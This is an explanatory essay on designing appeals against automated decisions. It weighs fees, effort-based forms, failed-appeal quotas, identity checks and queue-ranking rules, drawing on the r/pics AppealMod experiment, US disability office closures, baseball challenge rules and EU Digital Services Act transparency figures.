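A stronger penalty would be to make default decisions binding. This would suit disputed debts, since a creditor that can't produce its evidence shouldn't be collecting the money. It is riskier for suspended accounts, because the platform was right in about two-thirds of the few suspension cases that the Appeals Centre could review. Automatic reinstatement would therefore bring back many people who were rightly banned, including scammers, who would quickly learn which platforms don't answer. For suspensions, it is safer to charge platforms a higher fee when they don't respond.

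The charge also has to reach someone who can fix the problem. When a municipality repays a claims firm, taxpayers pay, and the officials who chose the valuation model may never notice. The same can happen in a large company if the legal department pays the fees and the moderation team never sees the appeal decisions. Billing the department that runs the software and sending it a list of the overturned cases would cost almost nothing.

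Bulk filing becomes a business when the filer's reward is out of proportion to what the affected person gains. Paying representatives a share of the money they recover keeps their reward proportionate, but it makes small claims unattractive to them, as the British ombudsman's fee on representatives did. For a small but common error, it is better to pay one representative properly for a test case and require the decision-maker to apply the result to everyone affected. If a valuation model has overvalued 5,000 homes by €10,000 each, the decision-maker would then pay €592 once instead of up to €3 million.

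## Does extra effort deter only the weak appeals?

A decision-maker that can't charge for appeals can screen them by requiring effort instead, usually by making people fill in a form. The best test of this approach comes from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators run each community.

Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) argue in *AppealMod* that Reddit's normal appeal process left moderators with nearly all the work. A banned user could appeal with a single sentence. The moderators then read through the user's old posts, asked questions and waited for replies. One moderator had started telling users to write at least 200 words.

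### A five-minute form on r/pics

The researchers tested their alternative on r/pics, a picture-sharing community with more than 29 million members. Between April and August 2022, 880 permanently banned users appealed, and software randomly assigned each of them to one of two routes. Moderators saw appeals on the normal route immediately. Users on the other route got an automatic reply with a link to a form, and moderators saw nothing until the user completed it.

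The form required users to copy out the reason for the ban, describe the rule in their own words, explain what they had done and say how they would behave in future. They also had to pick which of five sample comments r/pics would allow. Half of those who finished took less than five minutes.

| | Normal route | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
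| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| **Appeals granted** | **48** | **42** |
| Granted, as a share of those seen | 11% | 32% |

Seven in ten people gave up at the form, yet moderators granted almost as many appeals as they did without it. People whose first message was rude were more likely to give up. Software that scores text for rudeness classed 57 of the 442 first messages as toxic, and only 8.7% of the people who sent those completed the form, compared with 32.7% of the others. That spared the moderators a lot of abuse, but rudeness is a poor guide to merit. Somebody banned by mistake may well be angry, and the software also flags people who quote the words that got them banned.

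A better measure of merit is an appeal's chance of success without the form. To estimate it, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on 6,543 appeals from 2021, of which moderators had granted 846. The model predicted success from the words and pairs of words in a first message. They then applied it to the first messages of the 442 users, who had written them before they knew about the form. Users whose predicted chance was ten percentage points higher had 40% higher odds of completing the form.

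So the form did deter weak appeals more than strong ones. But the same fitted model implies that only about two thirds of people with an even chance of success completed it, and that a quarter of those with almost no chance also did.

### How many good appeals did the form stop?

The difference between 48 and 42 successes could easily be due to chance, but it could just as easily include a real loss of good appeals. These numbers are consistent with anything from a fall of about 40% in the success rate to a rise of almost 30%. Reliably detecting a fall of one fifth would have required roughly 2,900 appeals on each route.

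The total could also combine two effects that offset each other. After the experiment, a moderator speaking for the team said that users who knew the guidelines and promised to follow them had done enough to be unbanned. If the form made moderators more generous, some of the 42 successful appeals would have been refused on the normal route, and these would have made up for good appeals that people abandoned. The researchers could have tested this by showing moderators a random sample of the 311 abandoned messages without telling them which messages had been abandoned.

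Moderators reviewing appeals on r/pics were mostly deciding whether to give somebody a second chance, and they favoured people who apologised. They sometimes found that they had misjudged a ban, for instance because they had missed a joke, but a successful appeal didn't necessarily mean that the ban had been a mistake. A form that asks which rule you broke and what you'll do differently is awkward for somebody who broke no rule. The marketplace seller whose account the software closed by mistake would have to confess to something they hadn't done or dispute the question's premise.

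A form is also useless to people who don't know what they are appealing against. In a three-week pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form wrote that they didn't know why moderators had banned them, so the researchers added the step of copying out the reason. They also excused people from the form if their ban notice gave no reason, and any lender that sends one-line refusals would need to do the same.

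Atreja and colleagues collected no demographic data, so they can't tell whether the form deterred some groups more than others. They suspect it was harder for people whose first language isn't English. Volunteer moderators issued the bans, and the stakes were low because a banned user can still look at the pictures. Somebody who has lost a disability benefit has much more reason to persist with a form, but may also find it much harder to complete.

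### Disability benefits: the wrong people gave up

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of closing local US Social Security Administration offices. Staff there help people apply for disability benefits, which involves long forms about medication, treatment and past jobs. Officials elsewhere make the medical decisions, so a closure makes applying harder without changing who decides. Humans decided these cases, which were first applications rather than appeals, but appeals involve similar paperwork.

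The agency had closed 118 offices since 2000. Areas that lose an office may differ from areas that keep one, so Deshpande and Li compared places that had just lost their nearest office with places that would lose theirs more than two years later. Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who ended up with benefits fell by 16%. If the extra hassle had mainly put off people with weak cases, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications.

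In the average postal area, each closure led to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer successful ones every quarter. Nearly four in five of the people who gave up would therefore have qualified, compared with about 55% of applicants in general. (This assumes that the closures didn't also weaken the applications people still sent. Some of those probably did get worse without an official's help.)

| Applicants | Fall in applications |
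|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| **Refused at first, approved on appeal** | **34%** |
| Approved at first, might recover | 17% |
| Approved at first, not expected to recover | 3% |
| Didn't finish high school | 14% |
| College graduates | 5% |

The biggest fall by far was among people the agency would have refused at first but approved on appeal. Their cases were sound but hard to prove, which is the kind of case an appeals system is for. People with the most obvious disabilities and people with no case hardly reacted.

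The added burden looks small. The drive to the nearest office took ten minutes longer, and the wait there about five. Distance explained only 4% of the fall in applications, while crowding at the remaining offices explained more than half. People behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100, although many had earned under $5,000 a year before applying. They more likely gave up because they couldn't get help than because they valued their time so highly.

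Hassle doesn't always have this effect. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which households had to apply for a welfare programme in person instead of being enrolled automatically, and mainly richer households stayed away. In an American experiment, help with applying for food assistance brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than existing recipients. The type of burden probably explains much of the difference. Queuing for an hour costs a well-paid person more, whereas a complicated form is hardest for people who left school early. The r/pics form was short and asked about something the user had just done, but a benefit appeal is usually more like the disability application.

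Review capacity also affects whether losing some strong appeals is acceptable. The company described earlier has 220,000 appeals, of which 30,000 are strong. Suppose a form deters three quarters of the weak appeals and a fifth of the strong ones. If the company can review only 19,500 appeals and picks them at random, the form raises the number of corrected errors from about 2,400 to 5,900. If it can review every appeal, the form reduces corrections from 27,000 to 21,600, and the company saves about £550 in review costs for each correction lost.

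### What happens when AI fills in the form

The r/pics experiment ended three months before ChatGPT was released. A chatbot can now write the apology, summarise the rule and pick out the acceptable comments in seconds, so a user who isn't serious has little reason to give up. A moderator from another community had warned the researchers that an automated check would become less useful once people worked out what to answer.

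AI also helps people who struggle with forms. Schmitz and colleagues list burdens that AI agents can take over, such as understanding the rules, writing in legal language, finding documents and tracking deadlines. The closed Social Security offices used to help with much of this. AI therefore makes it easier to file a weak appeal, but it should also keep some people with strong appeals from giving up.

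Job applications provide the best measurements of how AI weakens effort as a signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from Freelancer.com, where workers write short proposals to win coding jobs. The data show how long workers spent on each proposal, and a language model graded how well each proposal fitted the job. Before chatbots, workers who spent longer wrote better-fitting proposals. Employers then valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in fit the same as a $26 price cut, but by 2024 that value had fallen to about $15. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time got higher grades.

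Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined the launch of that tool in April 2023. The correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell them apart from letters written with it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Reviewers who stop trusting appeal letters might also fall back on the age of an account or the length of a credit history, which would put honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

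The damage may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments on hiring and start-up investment in which giving applicants access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' mistakes by only 4 to 9%. Access reduced mistakes about applicants from non-English-speaking countries, because it helped the experts among them more than the non-experts. ChatGPT could similarly help people who have sound appeals but poor English.

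Appeals also differ from job applications in what the writing is for. An employer reads a cover letter for signs of an ability that is hard to observe. A loan officer reviewing an appeal mainly needs to know whether the applicant paid off the debt, and good prose was never much evidence of that. When AI makes letters easy to write, the effort of writing screens out fewer appeals, but the lender can still ask for proof of payment.

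### Harder signals: interviews and bans on AI

One response is to ask for something that AI can't easily produce. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can show their ability through written work or through evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised trial. When AI makes good writing easy to imitate, able applicants have to produce more of it to stand out, and this extra work can exceed the work AI saves. If the harder-to-fake evidence alone deters imitators, nobody needs to compete on writing.

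The nearest equivalent for appeals is an interview. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, the AI agents were better at picking up information relevant to hiring. But according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, and appeals offices are short of review time.

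An interview can also deter people. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants (26%) completed an AI interview, close to the 30% who completed the r/pics form. The experiment included only people who had finished the interview, so it can't show whether the dropouts were weaker candidates. Interviews may also become easier to fake, since Schmitz and colleagues already include synthetic voices among the tools that could deal with officials on a person's behalf.

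A ban on using AI to write appeals would be hard to enforce. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, became longer and showed more expertise after the site banned AI-generated content, but fewer people took part. A similar ban for appeals would most hurt people who can't write a good letter alone, and cheats would ignore it.

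### Questions that collect facts

A form can be useful even if it isn't tedious enough to deter anyone. The r/pics moderators said that the answers gave them context they couldn't find in a user's profile and saved several rounds of messages.

A good form would ask the woman with the stale debt which entry is wrong, when she paid and what the payment reference was. A chatbot can tidy up her answers, but she has to supply the reference. It could also invent a reference for somebody who never paid, so the question works only if the lender checks the answer with the bank. AI can write anybody a good answer to "How will you behave differently in future?", and no reviewer can check it.

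Collecting better facts saves time on each review, but it doesn't replace deterring weak appeals. If everyone used AI to complete the company's form, all 220,000 appeals would arrive. If the answers still cut the time for each review by a quarter, the same staff could decide 26,000 appeals instead of 19,500 and correct about 3,200 errors instead of 2,400. The roughly 800 extra corrections would be worth the cost of a web form, but the total would be far below the 5,900 corrections possible with a form that still deterred most weak appeals.

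Questions about facts can also hurt people, as Robodebt's requests for old payslips did. A form should therefore ask only for information that the person can find more easily than the decision-maker can. For example, a welfare agency has no good reason to ask for weekly wages it already has on file.

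## Can quotas and identity checks stop abuse?

A limit on how many appeals each person may send still works when chatbots can fill in the forms, as long as the decision-maker can tell people apart. There are three main kinds of limit. A fixed quota gives everyone the same number of appeals in a given period. A failed-appeal quota counts only unsuccessful appeals, so people can keep appealing as long as they keep winning. A suspension rule lets people appeal freely until they have sent several plainly baseless appeals, after which the decision-maker stops processing their appeals for a while.

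Suppose an online marketplace's software removes 12 of a careful seller's listings in a year, all by mistake, and 12 of a scammer's, all correctly. Both appeal every removal. As in the earlier example, reviewers overturn 90% of the wrong decisions they see and 5% of the right ones.

| | Seller's appeals reviewed | Seller's listings restored | Scammer's appeals reviewed | Scammer's listings restored |
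|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 12 | 10.8 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Fixed quota of three | 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Three failed appeals allowed | 11.7 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| Suspension after five baseless appeals | 12 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 0.26 |

(The last row assumes that reviewers treat all of the scammer's failed appeals as baseless and none of the seller's.)

The fixed quota leaves the seller with more than nine wrong removals. The failed-appeal quota saves almost as much work on the scammer's appeals and does the seller very little harm. But it depends on reviewers being good at recognizing wrong decisions. If they overturned only 30% of them, the seller would reach her limit after about four appeals and get back one or two of her 12 listings. The decision-maker would also have a reason to reject appeals, since each rejection brings the appellant closer to the limit.

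### Baseball: win and keep your challenge

Major League Baseball introduced a quota on failed appeals in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, a human umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and a camera system makes the final ruling. Here a machine reviews a human's decision rather than the reverse, but players face the same choice about when to use a limited number of appeals.

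Under the rules described in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), each team starts with two challenges, keeps a challenge that succeeds and loses one that fails. A team with none left gets one more at the start of each extra inning. Players made 10,557 challenges over the first season and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

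Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, work out when a challenge is worth the risk. Let *B* be the value of correcting the call, *p* the chance of success and *L* the value of an appeal kept in reserve. A successful challenge gains *B*, and a failed one loses *L*. A team should therefore challenge when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

They measure *B* and *L* in runs, the points that decide a baseball game. In one first-inning call, the Kansas City player Starling Marte was out with two teammates on base, which ended his team's turn to bat. Correcting the call would have been worth 0.782 runs, and a failed challenge would have lost his team about 0.09, so a challenge was worthwhile if it had at least a 10% chance of success. He let the call stand, although tracking data suggest it was wrong. Nathaniel Lowe challenged a call that was worth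 0.032 runs. He won, but he would have needed to be 73% sure for the challenge to be worthwhile.

*L* rises when a team is down to its last challenge. For a first-inning correction worth 0.1 runs, a batter on the home team needs a 47% chance of success with two challenges left and 61% with one. *L* falls towards the end of the game because there are fewer calls left to save a challenge for. In Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), which covers games up to mid-June, teams with both challenges left won 60% of their challenges in the first inning (245 of 407) but only 36% in the ninth (109 of 300). Some of the difference may reflect higher stakes late in a close game, which raise *B*. An appeals quota that resets every January would probably attract weak appeals in December, when people have little reason to save their remaining challenges. Counting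 failed appeals over the past 12 months would avoid this.

Quotas can also make people too cautious. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues applied their rule to 983 games from the second half of the season. Under the rule, there would have been 6.14 challenges a game instead of the actual 4.59. The modelled success rate was lower, at 44% instead of 55%, but the challenges recovered 18.5% more value in runs. When a quota limits appeals, a high overturn rate may likewise mean that people are bringing only their safest ones.

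Even professional players who have a challenge left let many wrong calls stand. When a ball-strike call was wrong by one to three inches, Lee and colleagues found that the batting side challenged roughly 19 to 30% of the time and the fielding side 31 to 65%. Having one challenge left instead of two made only a modest difference, so players probably didn't notice many of these mistakes, rather than saving their challenges.

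### When an appeal in reserve is worth nothing

Suppose the careful seller values keeping an appeal in reserve at £50. Under a failed-appeal quota, she'll contest a £500 account ban if her chance of winning is above 9%, but she'll contest the removal of a £20 listing only if her chance is above 71%. Under a fixed quota, she would never contest the listing's removal, because she loses the £50 appeal even if she wins. A failed-appeal quota therefore works like a £50 fee that is refunded if she wins, except that she doesn't have to pay any cash.

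But *L* depends on how many decisions a person expects to contest. The woman with the stale debt may be appealing against the only loan refusal of her life. An unused appeal is worth nothing to her, so the quota wouldn't deter her even if her case were hopeless. Failed-appeal quotas therefore work much better for platforms that make decisions about the same users every week than for lenders.

A limit on each client doesn't restrain representatives, because a firm with 10,000 clients has 10,000 allowances. It makes more sense to count the firm's failed cases across all its clients. The British ombudsman's £2,000 fee allowance already does something similar, since a failed case uses more than three times as much of it as a successful one.

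### Suspension under Article 23

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, requires platforms to suspend the processing of complaints from people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must warn them first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period. The rule also covers people who keep sending baseless reports about other users' posts.

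The platform must judge each case individually, weighing how many manifestly unfounded complaints the person sent in a given period, what share of all their complaints these were, how serious the misuse was and, if it can tell, what the person intended. Considering the share protects a busy shop that sends 500 complaints, 20 of them manifestly unfounded. According to the act's preamble, a complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson can see that it is unfounded without any real analysis, so losing isn't enough. The platform's terms must also explain its policy, with examples, and say how long suspensions last.

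The first transparency reports in a standard format under the DSA were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the largest platforms' reported figures for July to December 2025. The platforms imposed 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints, 92% of them at YouTube, and only 438 for unfounded reports about other people's posts.

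YouTube decided about 7 million complaints in that half-year, so it imposed one suspension for every 4.6 complaints. The other platforms that published outcomes imposed roughly one for every 280. If each YouTube suspension followed just two unfounded complaints, the suspended users would account for at least 3 million of the 7 million. Repeat abusers may send that many, or YouTube may have a low threshold for suspension or count something that other platforms don't. The platforms reported these figures themselves and used different definitions.

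The totals also don't show how many suspended users later had a valid complaint that nobody read. A platform could estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of the complaints it blocked.

### Judging the request or the person

British regulators focus more on the individual request. The UK's data protection regulator says organisations may refuse a manifestly unfounded request, such as one from someone who offers to drop it in return for money. The organisation must be able to justify the refusal, and it shouldn't assume a request is unfounded because the same person's earlier one was. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, lets platforms disregard manifestly unfounded complaints if they have a policy for recognising them. Under Article 23, by contrast, a person's past complaints can stop the platform from reading the next one.

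Courts in England can restrict vexatious litigants, people who persistently bring hopeless cases. After somebody has brought several claims that were totally without merit, a judge can make a civil restraint order, which requires them to get a judge's permission before starting another. The judge can stop a bad claim after a quick reading, before the other side has to do any work, and still let a good one go ahead.

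American law has a failed-appeal quota for prisoners who sue in federal court. Prisoners who can't afford the court fee normally pay it in instalments. After three cases that judges dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally hopeless, a prisoner has to pay the whole fee in advance. There is an exception for anyone in imminent danger of serious physical injury. An appeals system could similarly exempt people who are about to lose their home or their medical treatment. (These court rules mostly affect new lawsuits, and humans made most of the decisions in dispute.)

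Restraint orders take up judges' time, so courts can rely on them only if few people need one. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the effort of filing has so far kept vexatious litigants rare enough for courts to deal with them case by case. They warn that AI agents could make such cases much more common.

### One person, a hundred accounts

A quota only works if the decision-maker knows who is appealing. If each account gets three appeals a year, a scammer with 100 accounts gets 300. The value of keeping an appeal in reserve, *L*, also can't exceed the cost of getting another one. If a new account costs 10p and comes with its own allowance, *L* is at most 10p, and an appeal that could win £500 is worth sending with a one in 5,000 chance of success.

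Abuse of appeals is mainly a problem for platforms. A lender or benefits agency usually knows who its applicants are, because it checked before making the decision. Platforms can reduce abuse by allowing one review per decision, using a reference number from the notice. This prevents a scammer from appealing the same ban 50 times, and the platform doesn't need to know anyone's name. However, a scammer who loses 100 accounts can still send 100 appeals.

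Simple checks help only a little. Confirming an email address and a mobile number, as the CFPB now requires, makes it harder to create an extra identity but doesn't prevent it. In one case in the flooding dataset, Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain IP addresses, but determined campaigners can switch to others.

Schmitz and colleagues favour digital identity systems, which more than 100 jurisdictions already have in some form. Software can then enforce a limit per person. The agency can also fill in facts it already holds, so honest people have less to type.

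### Privacy and people without documents

Identity checks create new risks for people who have done nothing wrong. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that a breach at a contractor may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor used the photos to review appeals about age. Users who need to stay anonymous, such as political dissidents or women hiding from violent former partners, may also give up an account rather than send a passport to get it back.

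Cryptography can let a service count each person's appeals without learning their name. After one identity check, a user's phone stores a secret number *s*. To appeal, the phone computes a code from *s*, the name of the service and the year, and proves mathematically that *s* belongs to a registered person without revealing *s*. A person's code for an online marketplace stays the same throughout 2026, so the marketplace can count that person's appeals. Other services see different codes. EU countries have to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, and these wallets could store such a secret.

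That doesn't help people who have no documents to register with. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Many others have an expired passport or a surname that doesn't match their records. Checks also reject genuine people. If a check wrongly turned away 2% of the 30,000 wronged appellants in the earlier example, 600 people would lose their appeals before a reviewer read them. The credit bureau TransUnion, for example, doubted that Rebecca Sheppard had sent her own dispute.

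A platform can limit the harm from identity checks by requiring them only when several accounts appear to belong to the same person, for instance because they share bank details. It should also offer another route, such as an in-person check, because people who share a computer or a bank account, often families, will face identity checks more than anyone else.

### People whom the software keeps getting wrong

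Automated systems often make repeated mistakes about the same people. Somebody who shares a name with a debtor may fail one credit check after another, and a freelancer's irregular income can cause errors in a benefits system every month. Suppose 100 people receive one wrong decision each in a year and another 90 receive ten each. A fixed quota of two appeals per person would allow appeals against only 280 of the 1,000 wrong decisions, even though more than half of the 190 people would never reach it. The other 720 decisions would all affect the people who received ten each.

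A quota that counts only failed appeals is kinder to people the software repeatedly misjudges, as long as reviewers recognise the mistake. If reviewers make the same mistake, these people use up their allowance fastest. Grouping decisions with the same cause into one appeal would help in both cases. If the software mistakes a seller's kitchen knives for weapons 12 times, she should have to explain this only once, and a rejection should count as one failed appeal rather than 12.

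### Ireland stops taking appeals by email

Quotas limit the number of appeals but not their length. Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information has tried to deal with long appeals by no longer accepting them by email. Since April 2026 it has taken appeals only through a web form or by post, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). The office reviews public bodies' decisions on requests for environmental information, not automated decisions.

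The office gave the news site two reasons: AI-written correspondence can be inaccurate, and it can contain a lot of irrelevant material. Internal emails show that staff hoped the form would cut down on lengthy AI-generated appeals, as two other Irish bodies had already done. One official thought the form would at least make the real argument quicker to find, because some appeals were so long that a reader risked missing or misinterpreting something.

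Other staff had doubts. One pointed out that people could paste AI text into the form, and another that AI might flood the office through the website anyway. An official who supported the change admitted that the office hadn't yet seen many such appeals, but said there was "no doubt they are coming". Accessibility was also a concern, and one suggestion was to encourage people to use the form while keeping the other channels open. The office says that its access officer helps people with disabilities and that the process remains accessible.

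The form's word limit probably matters more than the loss of email. In the earlier example, 25 of an office's 100 appeals grow from two pages to 40, which adds 81 hours of work. If a limit kept those 25 to four pages and one cited ruling each, they would add about five hours. A word limit is also one of the few burdens that AI makes lighter for honest people, since a chatbot can shorten a rambling letter in seconds. But the limit should apply only to the argument, because someone with six months of bank statements needs to be able to attach them all.

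Each appeal to the Irish office costs €50, and the emails contain nothing about how AI might get around the fee. The fee may explain why staff complained more about the length of appeals than about their number. Sending 1,000 automated appeals would cost €50,000, but expanding an appeal from two pages to 40 adds nothing to the fee.

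## Which appeals should a human see first, and which can a machine settle?

Fees, forms and quotas reduce the number of appeals, but the largest platforms would still receive millions. People in the EU contested 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

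*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up newer figures from the standardised reports for the second half of 2025. Services that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in those six months and reversed the original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them.

| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46% |
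| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 94% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67% |

The 45.3 million complaints average about 246,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, the platforms would need about 4,700 full-time reviewers for the EU alone. If each took two hours, as a proper loan review did in the earlier example, they would need 113,000.

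Google Search's missing outcomes are the largest gap in the reports, but there are others. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight social media platforms with the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Platforms are also supposed to state how accurate their software is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. X did so for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. A language in which the software often fails would be a good place to look for strong appeals.

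The accuracy figures also look odd next to the outcomes of complaints. Facebook and Instagram reported that 96% and 97% of their software's positive findings were right, yet they reversed 36% of the decisions users complained about. Both can be true if wrongly moderated users are between 10 and 20 times as likely to complain as correctly moderated ones. YouTube reported a lower accuracy, 86%, but reversed only 10% of the decisions users complained about. If both figures are right and comparable, YouTube's wrongly moderated users were less likely to complain than its correctly moderated ones, which is hard to believe. Either its reviewers miss many errors or the two figures cover different kinds of decision.

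### Why the order matters

Suppose an office can review 100 appeals each working day but receives 120. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after a year of 250 working days, 5,000 appeals are waiting. If the office takes them in order of arrival, a new one waits 50 working days. As long as the overload lasts, 20 people a day will in effect never get a review, whatever order the office uses, but which people miss out depends on that order.

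An office also needs some spare capacity, because appeals don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of unfinished appeals is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is arrivals divided by capacity. If the office can handle 100 appeals a day, that average is 19 when 95 arrive a day and 99 when 99 arrive.

A welfare agency with a fixed budget usually has to decide which appeals to review first instead of hiring more people. Appeals Centre Europe, by contrast, more than doubled its review team to cope with 43,000 disputes in a year, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

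### A ranking rule

A sensible rule is to review first the appeals with the highest value of

chance that the decision is wrong × harm of leaving it another week ÷ review time.

The first two terms multiply to give the expected harm of a week's delay. Review time belongs in the rule because a longer review delays the appeals behind it. Suppose two appeals have expected weekly harms *a* and *b* and review times *t* and *u*. Reviewing the first one first makes the second wait *t* longer, which adds *bt* of expected harm, while the opposite order adds *au*. The first order is better when *a*/*t* is greater than *b*/*u*. The mathematician W. E. Smith proved in 1956 that sorting a whole queue by this ratio, highest first, minimises the total harm from waiting.

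The three appeals below would rarely share a queue, but they show how the rule works. All the figures are invented.

| | Chance of error | Harm per week | Review time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed business account | 35% | £700 | 1 hour | 245 |
| Removed post | 50% | £2 | 3 minutes | 20 |
| Stopped benefit, counting money only | 40% | £100 | 1½ hours | 27 |
| Stopped benefit, counting each pound ten times | 40% | £1,000 | 1½ hours | 267 |

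If the office measures harm by money lost, the business owner goes well ahead of the benefit claimant. But £100 a week may be all the claimant has for food, and losing it can lead to eviction. If the office counts each pound she loses as ten, she goes first. The office can't get that weight from a formula, so somebody has to choose it and should do so openly.

In the money-only version, the removed post scores nearly as high as the benefit case, although its expected harm is 40 times smaller, because a reviewer can decide 30 posts in the time one benefit case takes. A manager whose bonus depends on the number of closed cases would put all the posts first. Some posts are also urgent. If a post advertises a protest tomorrow, the harm per week of keeping it down is far above £2 today and zero after the protest.

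### Comparing ways to order a queue

Suppose 1,000 appeals arrive and there is time to review 200. To keep the sums simple, every review takes equally long and reviewers make no mistakes. The appeals fall into three groups:

- 100 are about closed accounts. A fifth of these closures are wrong, and each wrong one does £1,000 of harm.
- 300 are about removed posts where the software has probably erred. Four fifths of the removals are wrong, and each does £20 of harm.
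- 600 are about other removed posts. A tenth of the removals are wrong, again with £20 of harm each.

| Order | Errors corrected | Harm undone |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 64 | £5,200 |
| Likeliest errors first | 160 | £3,200 |
| Highest stakes first | 53 | £20,700 |
| Chance of error × harm | 100 | £21,600 |
| Same, but with 20 reviews picked at random | 92 | £21,400 |

Ranking by merit alone corrects the most errors and would overturn 80% of the decisions reviewed, but it undoes the least harm because the reviewers never reach the appeals over closed accounts. Ranking by stakes does nearly as well as the full rule here, but only because the stakes differ by a factor of 50. If the stakes were similar, most of the gain would come from predicting which decisions are wrong.

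First come, first served works badly, but it requires no prediction, people can see why they are waiting, and a well-written letter doesn't get anyone ahead. Ranking appeals by what people write invites exaggeration, and someone can easily use a chatbot to describe a hobby account as a family's only livelihood. The decision-maker should therefore base any ranking on facts it already holds, such as an account's past sales or the size of the benefit.

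The random reviews add about £170 of harm in this example, but the office learns from them whether its predictions are right. If a software update began to wrongly remove 40% of the posts in the third group instead of 10%, ranking alone would keep sending reviewers elsewhere and nobody would notice. With a random share, reviewers would see about 12 of those posts in each batch and find about five errors instead of the expected one.

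Many offices also move appeals up the queue as they age, so that low-ranked ones don't wait forever. This works when the overload is temporary. If the overload is permanent, every appeal eventually gets old and the queue gradually moves back towards order of arrival.

### Choosing 65 out of 558,235

Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds through a trust, ranks appeals very differently. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company. According to the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it received 558,235 cases in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions. That is about one decision for every 8,600 cases, so an individual user can't rely on the board for a remedy.

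According to the Oversight Board's account of its procedure, staff first filter cases by criteria that the board and its case selection committee have set. They then read the remaining cases and draw up a longlist. The committee cuts this to a shortlist and chooses cases from it. In the board's original design, a panel of five members then decided each case within 90 days of Meta's final decision.

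The Oversight Board looks for cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. Its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) adds "precedential impact" and a spread of regions and languages. The board has to seek that spread deliberately, because the United States and Canada supplied 33% of the cases in 2024, while sub-Saharan Africa supplied 3%.

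The newest case shows how little the individual's loss matters in this ranking. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. A human reviewer found that the picture broke the rules, and Meta disabled the account. The owner never appealed, but Meta referred the case to the Board because it raises the question of when a profile picture or name is enough to justify a ban.

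Such a ranking makes sense when *V*, the value to everybody of a correction, is much larger than the appellant's own stake. On the board's advice, Meta now lets people avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million users started the exercise in the first few months of 2025. The board could not have helped that many people by deciding their cases one at a time. But Meta only has to respond to the board's recommendations, not follow them, and it had declined 46 of 317 by August 2025.

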